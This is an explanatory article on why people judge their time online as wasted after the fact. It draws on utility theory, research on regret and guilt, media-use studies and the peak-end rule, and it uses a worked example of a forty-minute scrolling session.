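# Biases in Retrospective Judgments of Whether Time Online Was Wasted

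## What does it mean to say that time online was wasted?

A retrospective judgment of time online is a person's assessment of a session of social media, video or browsing after it ends. This judgment can differ from how the session felt, as when someone enjoys an evening of short videos but calls it a waste of time the next morning. Psychologists have studied similar gaps for decades, often using film clips and medical procedures, and researchers who study phones now ask people about regret directly. There are two broad explanations for the gap. Memory, beliefs about screens or the wish to give a respectable answer may distort the later judgment, or the person may have considered something besides enjoyment, such as lost sleep. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the person was judging, which is unclear from the phrase "that was a waste of time".

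### Four kinds of utility

Much of the vocabulary comes from economics, where "utility" means roughly how good or bad an outcome is for someone. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of the word. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, utility was pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. This is called *decision utility*, and it can differ greatly from how an outcome feels. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock whenever the toast comes out. The patient forgets the shock by the next morning and so has no preference between the toasters. Their decision utilities are therefore equal, even though using one of them is much more unpleasant.

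People with ordinary memories can also choose things they will not enjoy. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, review evidence that people do not reliably predict how much pleasure their choices will bring. Opening an app therefore shows that a person was inclined to use it at that moment, but it shows little about how the next half hour felt.

The other three kinds of utility concern feeling. *Moment utility* is how good or bad an experience feels at a given instant. *Experienced utility* is the total of moment utility over an episode, counting how long each feeling lasted. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have felt. Kahneman and his co-authors call moment utility "instant utility", and both they and the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* call the sum "total utility".

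*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) uses a course of painful daily injections to argue that feelings add up over time. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that the total pain is a sum. For a continuous experience, the total U is the area under the curve of feeling u(t) plotted against time, U = ∫ u(t) dt, where stretches below the neutral line count as negative.

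Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total experienced utility of an episode is an integral over time of moment utility, possibly after some rescaling of the ratings, exactly when three conditions hold. Adding a neutral stretch must leave the total unchanged. Raising the feeling at any moment must never lower the total. Replacing one part of the episode with a part that has a higher total must raise the total of the whole. No rescaling is needed if equal steps on the rating scale stand for equal differences in feeling. It also follows that rearranging the good and bad minutes of an evening doesn't change its experienced utility.

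### A forty-minute session

A person might scroll on their phone in bed for forty minutes and rate each five-minute block from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral. If the ratings are 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1 and −2, they sum to 14. Multiplying that sum by five minutes gives the session's experienced utility, 70 rating-minutes. The average is 1.75 per minute, so the session was pleasant overall.

Now suppose that sleep would have been worth 2 a minute, so forty minutes of it would have been worth 80. If going straight to bed was the only other option, that 80 is the *opportunity cost* of the session, meaning the value of the best thing the person could have done instead. The session was pleasant, but it was the worse choice because it was worth 10 less than the sleep.

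| Minutes elapsed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the block | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Session, total so far | 15 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Sleep, total so far | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The running totals show that the loss came in the last fifteen minutes. The first twenty-five minutes were worth 70, compared with 50 for sleep. The last fifteen added nothing on balance, while sleep would have added 30. If the person had been able to put the phone down after twenty-five minutes and sleep for the rest, the evening would have been worth 100. "I wasted the evening" and "I should have stopped sooner" can therefore both be reactions to the same eight ratings, but they suggest different remedies.

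The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that "2 a minute" stands for a later benefit, such as a better mood the next day, since nobody can rate a minute of sleep while asleep. A mood half a point better for two hours and forty minutes would add up to the 80. The second, which follows the approach of Kahneman and colleagues, is that such effects count when the person feels them, so tomorrow's tiredness lowers tomorrow's ratings and does not change tonight's 70.

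Adding the ratings also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. If strong feelings deserve more weight than the raw ratings give them, each rating might be squared, keeping its sign, before adding. The session would then score 200 and the sleep 160, reversing the ranking. Whether the evening was the worse choice depends on the scale as well as the ratings, which is a reason for caution whenever a study adds up answers on a seven-point scale.

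### Four things a person might say afterwards

"I did not enjoy it" is a report of remembered utility and concerns only how the session felt. It would be false of the example session as a whole, though it fits the last five minutes well enough.

People who say "I feel guilty" about their time online are judging it against a standard. Reinecke and Meier (2020), in *Guilt and media use*, describe guilt as a response to acts that clash with a person's own standards or sense of who they want to be. They list three triggers: the content, the user's conduct inside a game or platform, and media use itself, especially when it seems meaningless or gets in the way of other obligations. The last trigger often brings to mind something else the person could have done, but people can feel guilty without thinking of an alternative. For example, a passenger on a night bus with nothing better to do may still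 feel guilty for watching a cruel video.

Research on emotions suggests that "guilt" is a slightly odd word for how people feel about solitary scrolling. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, gave 50 people a story in which they leave their shoes on the bathroom floor and somebody trips in the dark and breaks a foot. When the victim was their mother, expected guilt averaged 7.8 out of 10, against 5.3 when they broke their own foot. Expected regret hardly differed. When the researchers asked 96 students to recall a real episode of guilt or regret, 42 of the 48 guilt stories involved harm to someone else, compared with 30 of the 48 regret stories. An evening of scrolling mostly harms the scroller, so one would expect people to describe the feeling as regret. But the other six guilt stories included some about people failing to live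 up to their own intentions, which is close to what media researchers mean by guilt. A survey that offers only the word "guilty" probably measures some regret too.

Guilt can also change the experience being judged. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a survey by Leonard Reinecke, Tilo Hartmann and Allison Eden in which 471 people recalled the previous day. Those who were most tired after work or school were more inclined to see their media use as procrastination, which put them at greater risk of guilt. That guilt was associated with less recovery and vitality afterwards. If guilt sets in while the person is still scrolling, it lowers moment utility, so the sum of moment utility already includes its effect.

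Regretting time online means comparing it with an alternative. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, define regret as the self-blaming emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that things would be better had they decided differently. The person must also have had a hand in the outcome. In the running example, sleep would have brought 10 more rating-minutes than the time online, which gives grounds for regret. If the person would have lain awake feeling neutral, the alternative was worth 0 and gives no grounds for regret about how the time felt. People can also regret falling short of a standard they hold for themselves. Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues, in *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt*, found in two studies with 1,998 Chinese and American participants that people feel more regret over falling short of the person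 they would ideally like to be than over falling short of the person they think they ought to be.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) apply this account to social media, treating regret as a comparison of what a session gave with what it displaced. They followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. Regret after sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than after daytime sessions of the same length (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58). This difference would be expected if people count the lost sleep, but it doesn't show that they do. Late sessions may simply have felt worse, and the researchers asked about regret, meaningfulness and time but not enjoyment. In interviews, some participants also described feeling regret from the start, when they knew they were scrolling to avoid a task, so people sometimes make the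 comparison before the session ends.

Calling time a waste also implies that it could have been better spent, but it doesn't require self-blame, since a boss can waste an employee's afternoon. *Who Wasted My Time?* (Holtz, Harold and colleagues, 2026), which presents a five-item scale for this complaint at work, treats waste as a value judgment: time feels wasted when it contributes too little to what a person is trying to achieve, however many minutes were involved. That judgment depends on ranking some activities above others, such as work above talk, as an anecdote in Nautilus' *For Billions of People, “Wasting Time” Makes Little Sense* illustrates. The social psychologist Robert Levine complained to a student from Burkina Faso that he had wasted a morning talking in a café. The student could not see how, since a person who is not doing one thing is doing another.

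In practice, people also consider enjoyment when ranking activities. In *Evaluations of what is a good or bad use of time*, Tsang (2024) asked 357 people about twenty everyday activities. They judged whether each was a good or bad use of time by how much they liked it and how relevant it was to their goals. Whichever factor came up first in the questionnaire counted for more. So when two people call an activity a waste, one may mean mostly that it was boring and the other mostly that they neglected their goals.

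### How researchers collect the reports

*Experience sampling* comes closest to measuring moment utility in daily life. A device, once a pre-programmed beeper and now usually a phone, prompts people at many points in the day to report what they are doing and how they feel. Feelings can be tracked more finely in a laboratory. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's study, participants watched film clips while turning a knob that lit a row of fifteen lamps, red for bad feelings and green for good ones, and a computer logged the knob's position every second. In the field, an ordinary schedule of prompts would catch at most two of the eight blocks in the example, so researchers have to average over many sessions and many people.

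In *day reconstruction*, people divide the previous day into episodes and then rate how they felt in each. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) discuss it as a way to measure experienced utility for economic appraisal. The method still relies on memory, but it ties the memory to a specific part of the day. Our scroller would probably enter the forty minutes as a single episode with one set of ratings, which wouldn't show the dip at the end.

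A *post-session question* is asked just after the person stops. Ahmed and colleagues installed an app that detected when someone left any of twelve social media and video apps, then asked for ratings of regret, meaningfulness, and time spent compared with time intended. The researchers discarded answers that came more than an hour late and kept 1,445 sessions. They call the design experience sampling because the prompts reach people in daily life. But the questions are about a finished session, so the answers are retrospective judgments and do not directly measure moment utility.

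The same participants completed an *end-of-day review*, which asked how much they agreed with "I feel regret about my overall phone use today." Their single answer covers the late scrolling along with messages, maps and anything else they used the phone for that day.

In a *general survey*, people judge an activity rather than a particular occasion. In a second study by Tsang, 227 people thought about either five of their goals or a single important one, and then said how much each of twenty activities felt like a waste of time. Those who thought about one goal saw more waste. Both groups judged the same activities, so such answers are a poor guide to how any given evening went.

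When it is only practical to ask people afterwards, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the two. If someone recalls "about forty minutes, mostly a 2", the estimate is 80, close to the true 70.

### Two senses of "bias"

A later verdict can depart from experienced utility in two ways, and people use the word "bias" for both.

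In one sense, the verdict is wrong about how the session felt. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, explain why this mistake is easy to make. To judge a past episode, a person has to retrieve their feelings and then combine them across time, and both steps are prone to error. If the scroller says the next morning that the session was unpleasant on the whole, that conflicts with the eight ratings. Perhaps the unpleasant last five minutes coloured the memory. This would fit the peak-end rule, which holds that the most intense moment and the last one predict remembered utility well.

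In the other sense, the person is judging something other than how they felt, and may be right. "I should have gone to sleep" is true in the example, and seeing their own ratings would give the person no reason to take it back. A researcher would call it a bias only by assuming that every verdict is an attempt to recall enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgment has already made feeling the relevant standard, and they deny that this covers all human outcomes. There is a further dispute over whether feeling or the considered verdict should ultimately determine what is in a person's interests.

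People who regret time online or call it wasted can be wrong by their own standards, usually because they misjudge the alternative. Someone who stayed up scrolling may picture eight hours of sound sleep when they might have lain awake. Kahneman and Sugden describe a "focusing illusion", in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever currently has their attention. A tired person at seven in the morning is likely to be thinking about sleep, and may therefore overrate it. To check for this kind of error, researchers would need to know what the person would otherwise have done and how it would have felt, which ratings of the session don't measure.

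The difference matters for recommender systems, the software that picks what appears next in a feed. Such a system can learn from clicks and viewing time, from ratings that people give during use, or from surveys afterwards. On the example evening, the clicks show forty minutes of uninterrupted choosing, so a system that learns from them would offer more of the same at the same hour. The ratings given during use are higher for the first twenty-five minutes than for the last fifteen, but they leave out the lost sleep because people rate only what they are doing. A survey the next morning can take the sleep into account, but it also includes any errors of memory and imagination and gives little indication of which videos were at fault. A designer who treats all three as noisy measurements of one underlying preference will end up averaging measurements of different things.

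## Do people enjoy the time they later call wasted?

Many people expect to enjoy time online that they will later call wasted, but researchers have seldom tested this directly. The scroller in the forty-minute example enjoyed most of the session and still had reason to regret it. To learn how common such sessions are, researchers would need people to rate real sessions as they happen and then judge the same sessions later. Most studies collect only one of these ratings or ask people to imagine both. The clearest numbers come from imagined sessions, and people's reports of their actual use only partly agree with them.

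### Imagining an afternoon lost to a screen

Pham and Duff (2022), in *Regretful pleasure*, tried to explain how the same session could please someone at first and disappoint them later. They start from *flow*, a state of such complete absorption that people lose track of time and of themselves. They argue that flow, which psychologists usually treat as good, has a drawback when a person has other plans. Someone absorbed in a show has little attention left to remember that they meant to go running or to notice a reminder, and they misjudge how long they have been watching. During the show, watching is the only goal they have in mind, and they value it accordingly. When it ends, the run becomes a goal again, and the show now seems to have got in the way. If this explanation is right, displacing a plan should not affect pleasure during use but should reduce it afterwards.

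The researchers tested the idea with written scenarios. In the television version, the reader finally gets round to a series at the weekend. In one variant, the chores are done. In the other, the reader plans to watch for an hour or two, then go for a run and meet friends. Both variants continue with the same passage about becoming engrossed and watching one episode after another. Both end with the reader realising that hours have gone by, but in the second the reader has also missed the run and the friends. Other scenarios covered video games, social media, online shopping and video editing, and the choice of activity made no significant difference. Each participant read both variants, each about a different activity, and rated how they would feel during and after the session.

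In a pilot study, 235 undergraduates read the whole scenario before giving any ratings. They expected slightly less pleasure during use when the session displaced a plan (5.48 out of 7, compared with 5.71 when it didn't), which the theory had not predicted. But they already knew about the missed run when they rated the earlier part of the story, and this may have coloured their answers. In the main study, Pham and Duff therefore had participants rate their feelings after the passage about absorption, before reading the ending. Among these 245 people, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, the difference shrank to 5.37 compared with 5.48, which could be due to chance. The new order probably explains the change, although the participants in the main study were also older and more varied.

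| Average rating out of 7 | Pilot, no plan displaced | Pilot, plan displaced | Main study, no plan displaced | Main study, plan displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure during use | 5.71 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.37 |
| Regret during use | 2.26 | 2.53 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Pleasure afterwards | 4.56 | 3.45 | 5.19 | 3.99 |
| Regret afterwards | 3.50 | 4.72 | 3.51 | 4.70 |
| Overall gratification | 4.23 | 3.49 | 4.81 | 3.87 |

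In the main study, expected pleasure afterwards averaged 5.19 in the story where the session displaced nothing and 3.99 in the story where it displaced a plan. Between the session and its aftermath, expected pleasure fell by 1.38 points with a displaced plan and by 0.29 without one, so the displaced plan accounts for about 1.1 points of the drop. The pilot students expected a fall of 1.15 points even when they had nothing else to do, so some of them seem to have anticipated a let-down from hours of viewing that displaced nothing in particular.

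The gratification score also fell, from 4.81 to 3.87. It averages ratings of four statements: the session was rewarding, it was satisfying, the time was well spent, and it was a waste of time (reverse-scored). Pham and Duff report only the combined score, so it is unclear how many people would have called the session a waste.

The ratings of pleasure afterwards record how pleased, gratified and contented people think they would feel once the session is over. This differs from remembered utility, because a viewer can be cross with themselves at nine in the evening and still remember the afternoon as fun. The drop of 1.38 points is therefore not evidence that people revise their memory of how much they enjoyed the show.

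Participants in both studies read a scenario and did not watch anything themselves. The scenario told them that they were totally engrossed, so high pleasure ratings may partly reflect that description. It ended with the reader having spent most of the day on the couch instead of going out as planned, which made the expected response clear. Pham and Duff acknowledge that they could not easily separate participants' own feelings from their knowledge of social norms. The results show that people find the pattern familiar and can describe it, but they are weak evidence of its size in real sessions.

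### Leisure with work still waiting

Research on real pastimes supports the first half of the pattern, that a pending obligation does little to spoil the fun. O'Brien and Roney (2017), in *Worth the Wait?*, first established that people prefer to save leisure for last because they expect looming work to distract them. They then tested whether it does in three experiments, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Science Says You Should Take That Vacation Now* (2017). At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, participants played computer games either before or after a strenuous set of maths and word problems. University of Chicago students had massages and footbaths either before or after most of their midterm exams. In the last experiment, people ate snacks and watched funny videos either before or after a stressful task.

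Participants expected to enjoy pleasant activities less with work still to come, but they enjoyed them about as much in either order. They had overestimated how much the coming work would distract them. This error shrank when O'Brien and Roney reminded people how absorbing pleasant activities are. For example, people who first thought in detail about what eating the snacks and watching the videos would be like made better forecasts than people who did not.

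That last finding may explain why Pham and Duff's participants did not make the same mistake. They knew about the planned run and still expected to enjoy the show, but the scenario had just described them as thinking of nothing else, which in effect gave them the reminder. Both sets of results indicate that an absorbing pastime feels about as good even when people have something else to do.

If people misjudge how much unfinished work will bother them during a game, they may also misjudge how much a missed run will bother them afterwards. It might bother them less than they expect, or more.

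The experiments did not test the second half of the pattern. The games and massages ended on schedule and the work still got done, so nobody had a displaced plan to regret. The first half probably has limits too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Unearned Fun Tastes Just as Sweet* notes that some tasks may be so important that putting them off detracts from leisure. A student watching videos the night before a deadline could easily enjoy them less for this reason, and the session would then have low moment utility as well as a high opportunity cost.

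### Media use that conflicts with other goals

In daily life, the work often doesn't get done. In *Slacking Off or Winding Down?*, Reinecke and Hofmann (2016) used experience sampling to collect reports on 1,094 episodes of media use from 215 people. They separated media use that helps people recover from media use that amounts to procrastination. They also measured self-evaluation separately from well-being, which is useful because a person can be in a good mood and still think poorly of how they spent the last hour. People rated their self-evaluation between pairs of words such as "guilty" and "proud" or "unproductive" and "productive", and their well-being between pairs such as "sad" and "happy".

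*Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix* (Wirz, Nguyen and Möri, 2026), which reuses these scales, cites Reinecke and Hofmann for the view that people judge themselves harshly when they fail to keep their media use within the limits set by other demands. This view fits what Pham and Duff's participants imagined, but it does not establish whether people enjoyed the episodes they judged harshly.

There are reasons to expect either answer. Wirz and colleagues also cite work by Ellithorpe and others in which people who enjoyed their viewing more were more likely to keep watching, and so had more conflicts with their goals. If so, the most enjoyable sessions are the most likely to displace something else, and people should often regret time they enjoyed. But people do not always pick up a phone because they expect to enjoy it. *Procrastination out of Habit?*, a 14-day diary study of 347 people, examined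 television, computer and smartphone use that conflicted with more important tasks. The results suggest that automatic selection drives such use, particularly in people with strong media habits. People who open an app by reflex may not enjoy it, because they have not first judged that they would.

### Comparing reports from the moment with reports from memory

Naab, Karnowski and Schlütz (2019), in *Reporting Mobile Social Media Use*, made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of report, and found that students rated their use more favorably when recalling it in general than when reporting a recent instance. They first surveyed 112 German students about their general use of YouTube, WhatsApp and Facebook. Over the next two weeks, the students received three text messages a day at random times, each linking to a short questionnaire about their latest use of one of these platforms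 within the past hour. Naab and colleagues then averaged each student's questionnaire answers and compared them with the survey.

Students' answers were usually higher in the survey than in the reports from daily life. For YouTube, average agreement with the reason "to entertain myself" was 4.63 out of 5 in the survey but 3.58 in daily life. For Facebook, the averages were 3.80 and 2.94. The largest gap was for using WhatsApp to be close to others, which averaged 4.38 in the survey and 2.77 when students were asked about particular occasions. In the survey, students also remembered longer sessions and more automatic choices than they reported in daily life. They rated some things lower in the survey, such as the attention they paid to Facebook posts.

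Most of the correlations between the two kinds of report were low to moderate. For entertainment on YouTube, the correlation was zero to three decimal places, so students who gave higher answers in the survey did not tend to report more entertainment in daily life than other students. This is probably partly because nearly everyone gave a high answer in the survey, which left little variation between students. The 67 students with any reports about YouTube also averaged only three or four each, too few for a reliable estimate of each student's usual experience.

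Naab and colleagues suggest that people answering a general survey draw more on a shared image of each platform, such as YouTube as entertainment, than on their own sessions. Some of the gap may also arise because the questions were about reasons for use, and a general reason need not apply to every session. A student who watches YouTube for fun in two sessions out of three, and to fix a bicycle in the third, might rate entertainment as a reason 5, 5 and 1. The average is 3.67, close to the figure the students gave, yet "I use YouTube to entertain myself" still describes that student well.

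The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of memory. The survey came first, so it covered an earlier period than the daily reports. Naab and colleagues chose this order because two weeks of self-observation seemed to change later answers. When 27 students from a pilot study repeated the procedure, their survey answers matched their daily reports much better than before. The daily reports were not quite immediate either. Half arrived within about 13 minutes of the text message, but the average delay was 55 minutes, and the use they described could already be over.

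Naab and colleagues did not ask about regret, so their results do not contradict the idea that people enjoy a session and later call it a waste. The results do rule out the simpler idea that everything about time online looks worse in retrospect. A student could recall YouTube as more entertaining than it usually is and still regret the two hours they spent on it last night. People will think of different things when asked about a platform in general than when asked about a particular evening that had bad consequences.

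### Absorption, television and short videos

Pham and Duff's explanation relies on flow. Participants in their main study rated how often they experienced flow while using media, averaging 5.33 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the question named and described flow and was about media, which may have encouraged them to find examples.

In *Flow on Social Media?*, Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026) asked 40 students in Germany to list the activities in which they had experienced flow. The question did not mention media. Students answered it three times a day for five days, while an app logged their use of selected smartphone apps. Of the 673 flow experiences they reported, only 14 (about 2%) involved social media, compared with 26 for gaming and 19 for television or films. Students also reported less flow in periods when they used social media more than they usually did.

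The 2% figure is less surprising given how little time the students spent on social media. They used it on their phones for an average of 42 minutes a day, about 4% of a sixteen-hour waking day. Even if social media produced flow as readily as other activities, few of the reports would have involved it. Its share of flow still seems lower than its share of time, although the comparison is rough because one figure is a share of episodes and the other is a share of minutes. The students may also have forgotten brief periods of absorption.

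People may often enjoy their time online even if they rarely experience flow. Knierim and colleagues defined flow in their questionnaire by absorption, knowing what to do at each step and feeling in control, but people can laugh at a video without feeling much in control. They suggest that scrolling may instead produce "pseudo-flow", in which people are absorbed and lose track of time but use little skill and have no clear goal. Pseudo-flow would be enough to cause the forgetting that Pham and Duff describe, but it wouldn't necessarily be enjoyable.

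Television has raised a similar puzzle for decades. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who developed the theory of flow, helped to develop experience sampling in the late 1970s, and he and Robert Kubey were among those who brought the method to media research. Knierim and colleagues, summarising the research on flow, write that people report it more often at work than during passive leisure such as watching television, even though television appeals to them as a pleasure. Researchers call this the "paradox of work". Like the newer study, this finding concerns flow, and a relaxing evening of television may involve very little of it.

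Wirz and colleagues asked 415 British adults to recall the last time they had watched several videos in one sitting. A random half recalled television episodes on a streaming service such as Netflix, and the rest recalled short videos on an app such as TikTok. People felt guiltier and judged themselves more negatively after the short videos, even though those sittings averaged 56 minutes, compared with 194 for television. They also remembered the short videos as less entertaining. After accounting for viewing time, the type of video explained more of the variation in entertainment (about 14%) than in guilt (about 7%).

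People judged short videos more negatively and also remembered enjoying them less. The videos may really have been less enjoyable, and people may have judged them accordingly. But the entertainment score combined fun with meaning and learning something new, so a run of unrelated clips could be just as much fun and still score lower because it offered less of the other two. Since people rated everything afterwards, guilt may also have made them remember the videos as less entertaining. The random assignment does not settle which explanation is right, because it determined which session people recalled, not what they watched.

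### Sessions that were unpleasant all along

Some regret needs no special explanation, because the session was unpleasant at the time. A person who spends half an hour reading an argument between strangers, gets annoyed, and later wishes they had not bothered is remembering the experience correctly.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2025), Guo, Fu and colleagues collected unusually detailed evidence on which phone sessions people regret. For one week, 17 Android users ran a study app that prompted them to say why they had opened an app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. each day, it reminded them to review the screenshots from each sampled session and rate their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". The study covered 3,946 sessions. The screenshots made it harder for participants to misremember what they had done or to answer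 from a general impression of the app.

Participants regretted sessions most when they had opened an app with no specific goal, and next most when they had set out to browse social media. Regret was lower, and about equal, for sessions meant for entertainment and sessions meant for finding information. This counts against the idea that people simply regret whatever they did for fun, since they would then have regretted entertainment more than looking things up. One participant explained that going on Facebook as a deliberate break felt fine, but using it to zone out or put off a task did not.

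Within social media apps, regret was highest after sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comment threads, and lowest after messaging and searching. Some interview comments suggest that the regretted sessions were unpleasant at the time. One participant complained of "so many obnoxious comments" under political news. Another described recommended videos as random and of little value, and noticed their attention span shrinking as they watched. Later regret is most likely to be accurate for sessions like these.

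The evidence does not show that people enjoy the time they later call wasted, because Guo and colleagues did not ask how much people enjoyed themselves during use. The high regret after recommended videos could come from dull sessions or from enjoyable ones that went on too long. Screenshots accurately record what was on the screen, but they are a poor record of how it felt and leave out whatever the person was neglecting.

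Regret was common but not universal when people opened a social media app to browse. Average regret in these sessions was 3.95 out of 7, but the median was 5. People therefore expressed some agreement with the statement about regret in at least half of the sessions, while ratings near the bottom of the scale pulled the average down. The 181 sessions came from at most 17 people, so a few who browsed heavily and regretted it could have shifted these figures considerably.

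Guo and colleagues also found that when people opened an app to communicate, their average regret was only slightly higher if they drifted into other activities (3.02) than if they did nothing else (2.87). By comparison, Pham and Duff's participants expected 1.19 points more regret from a session that displaced a plan. The two situations differ, since someone who drifts from messages to a feed may still have answered the message, whereas the viewer in Pham and Duff's scenario misses the run. The comparison suggests that regret depends less on breaking an intention than on what the person lost by breaking it.

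### What a direct measurement would require

None of the studies described so far tracked how people felt during real sessions and then asked them to judge the same sessions after several delays. Guo and colleagues asked people to judge each session only once, after a delay that depended on when the session happened. Ahmed and colleagues asked about regret both after sessions and at the end of the day, but only the first answer concerned a particular session. Naab and colleagues compared two kinds of report without matching them to the same sessions. The drop of 1.38 points in Pham and Duff's main study measures what people expect to happen, and none of these studies provides an equivalent figure for what does happen.

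Measuring enjoyment may change it. A prompt every five minutes would break the absorption that is supposed to cause the problem, and might remind people of the time. Researchers could reduce this effect by prompting people at most once per session, at a random point, and could leave some sessions unprompted for comparison. They could then ask about each session only once, at a time chosen randomly from within minutes, that evening or a week later, so that an early answer would not shape a later one. They would also need to know what the person had planned to do instead.

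A long study of this kind looks practical. Aalbers et al. (2022) had 221 students report on their procrastination five times a day for 30 days while software logged their smartphone use. A similar study could ask people how they feel during a session, then ask about the same session later, to show how often people regret a session they enjoyed and how often they regret one that was not much fun at the time.

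## Do the best moment and the ending decide how a session is remembered?

In studies using film clips and cold water, psychologists recorded how people felt during an experience, then asked them to judge it afterwards. This work produced the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Researchers have rarely run such studies on phone use. If the rule applies to time online, a dull or guilty final few minutes could spoil the memory of a pleasant evening. But the rule concerns only how good or bad people remember an experience being, so it has less bearing on a judgment such as "I should have gone to sleep".

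### How a few moments stand in for the whole

Fredrickson and Kahneman think people's memory of an emotional episode is more like a handful of snapshots than a film, and quote the novelist Milan Kundera: "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". If memory were like a film, a person could replay it and add up the feelings, and long stretches would count for more than short ones.

According to the snapshot account, people remember only a few moments that stood out from a session, usually the most intense one and the last one. When asked how the session was, they average the feelings they had in those moments. Because these memories don't include how long the session lasted, its length doesn't affect the judgment.

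Remembered utility is roughly R = wP + (1 − w)E, where P is the feeling at the peak, E is the feeling at the end, and w is the weight on the peak, between 0 and 1. Every other moment has a weight of zero. The simplest version weights the peak and the end equally, so R = (P + E)/2. Since the weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts, R is an average, not a sum.

If people judge an unpleasant episode by averaging its moments, adding discomfort can make it seem less unpleasant, even though it should make the episode worse. In an earlier study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Varey and Kahneman showed people discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made by somebody else every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. Averaging the peak and final ratings gives 6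 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one, which matches people's judgments. But averaging all the ratings also matches them, giving 4.75 and 5. The result is evidence against the idea that people add up the discomfort, but it doesn't show that they rely on the peak and the end.

### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested people's memories of their own feelings. In their first study, 32 students at the University of California, Berkeley watched six pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. The clips had no plot, so a longer version showed more of the same thing. Each student saw half of the clips in a version lasting about half a minute and the other half in a version about three times as long. While watching, they reported their feelings by moving the knob described earlier. After each clip, they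 marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

The peak and the end together correlated 0.78 with overall ratings of the pleasant clips and 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Clip length correlated only 0.13 and 0.25 with the same ratings, respectively, and these correlations fell to about zero once the researchers accounted for the peak and the end.

One of the pleasant clips, which showed a puppy playing with a flower, is reasonably comparable to a run of cute videos. On a scale from −7 to 7, the best moment averaged 2.81 in the long version and 1.87 in the short one. But by the end of the long version, viewers had tired of the puppy and their feelings had fallen to −0.18, compared with 1.72 at the end of the short version. They rated the long version slightly lower overall, at 30 out of 100 compared with 34, even though most of the extra minute was pleasant.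 Its peak-end score was also lower, at 1.3 compared with 1.8. Only 16 students saw each version, so the small difference in overall ratings could be due to chance.

The study gives stronger evidence that the peak affects how people remember an experience than that the ending does. People felt steadily worse during the unpleasant clips, so the worst moment tended to come near the end, and the peak and end ratings were highly correlated (0.91). Once the researchers accounted for the peak, the ending of an unpleasant clip added almost nothing to their predictions of how people remembered it, but the ending of a pleasant clip added a modest amount.

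In the second study, 96 other students watched the same clips without the knob. At the end of the session, they ranked the clips by how suitable they would be for a pleasant or an unpleasant video. Half of them knew about the ranking in advance, and their order for the pleasant clips closely matched the ratings from the first study (0.81). The match was much weaker among students who had to rank the clips from memory (0.48). In their rankings, for example, the puppy moved up and a film of waves breaking on a beach moved down. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that these students may have judged the idea of each film, since a puppy with a flower sounds more appealing than waves. If so, the snapshot model is incomplete, because people may judge an experience partly by what they think such an experience is like.

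### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested the effect of an ending directly in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* by adding a slightly better ending to a painful experience. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which is still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand was used in each. The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

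Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one involved less pain overall. They had rated their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged about 8.4 in both, and in the long trial it then fell by 2.65 points. If we take the 60-second rating as the peak, the peak-end score is about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one, so the rule predicts the choice most students made.

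The choices also depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 noticed little or no warming, and only five chose the long trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the act of rating does not explain the result.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would keep a hand in slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after the first minute. They think other features of an experience matter besides its peak and end. How fast an experience improves also affects how people judge it, and they suspect that the opening moments sometimes dominate. Their experiment changed only the final part of the trial, so it provides little evidence about the peak.

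### Applying the rule to the forty-minute session

In the running example, the scroller rated the best five-minute block 4 and the last one −2, so the peak-end score is 1. The table compares this session with three others.

| Session | Ratings | Total (rating-minutes) | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, 15 minutes | 3, 4, 3 | 50 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Long session, stopped after 25 minutes | 3, 3, 2, 2, 4 | 70 | 2.80 | 4 |
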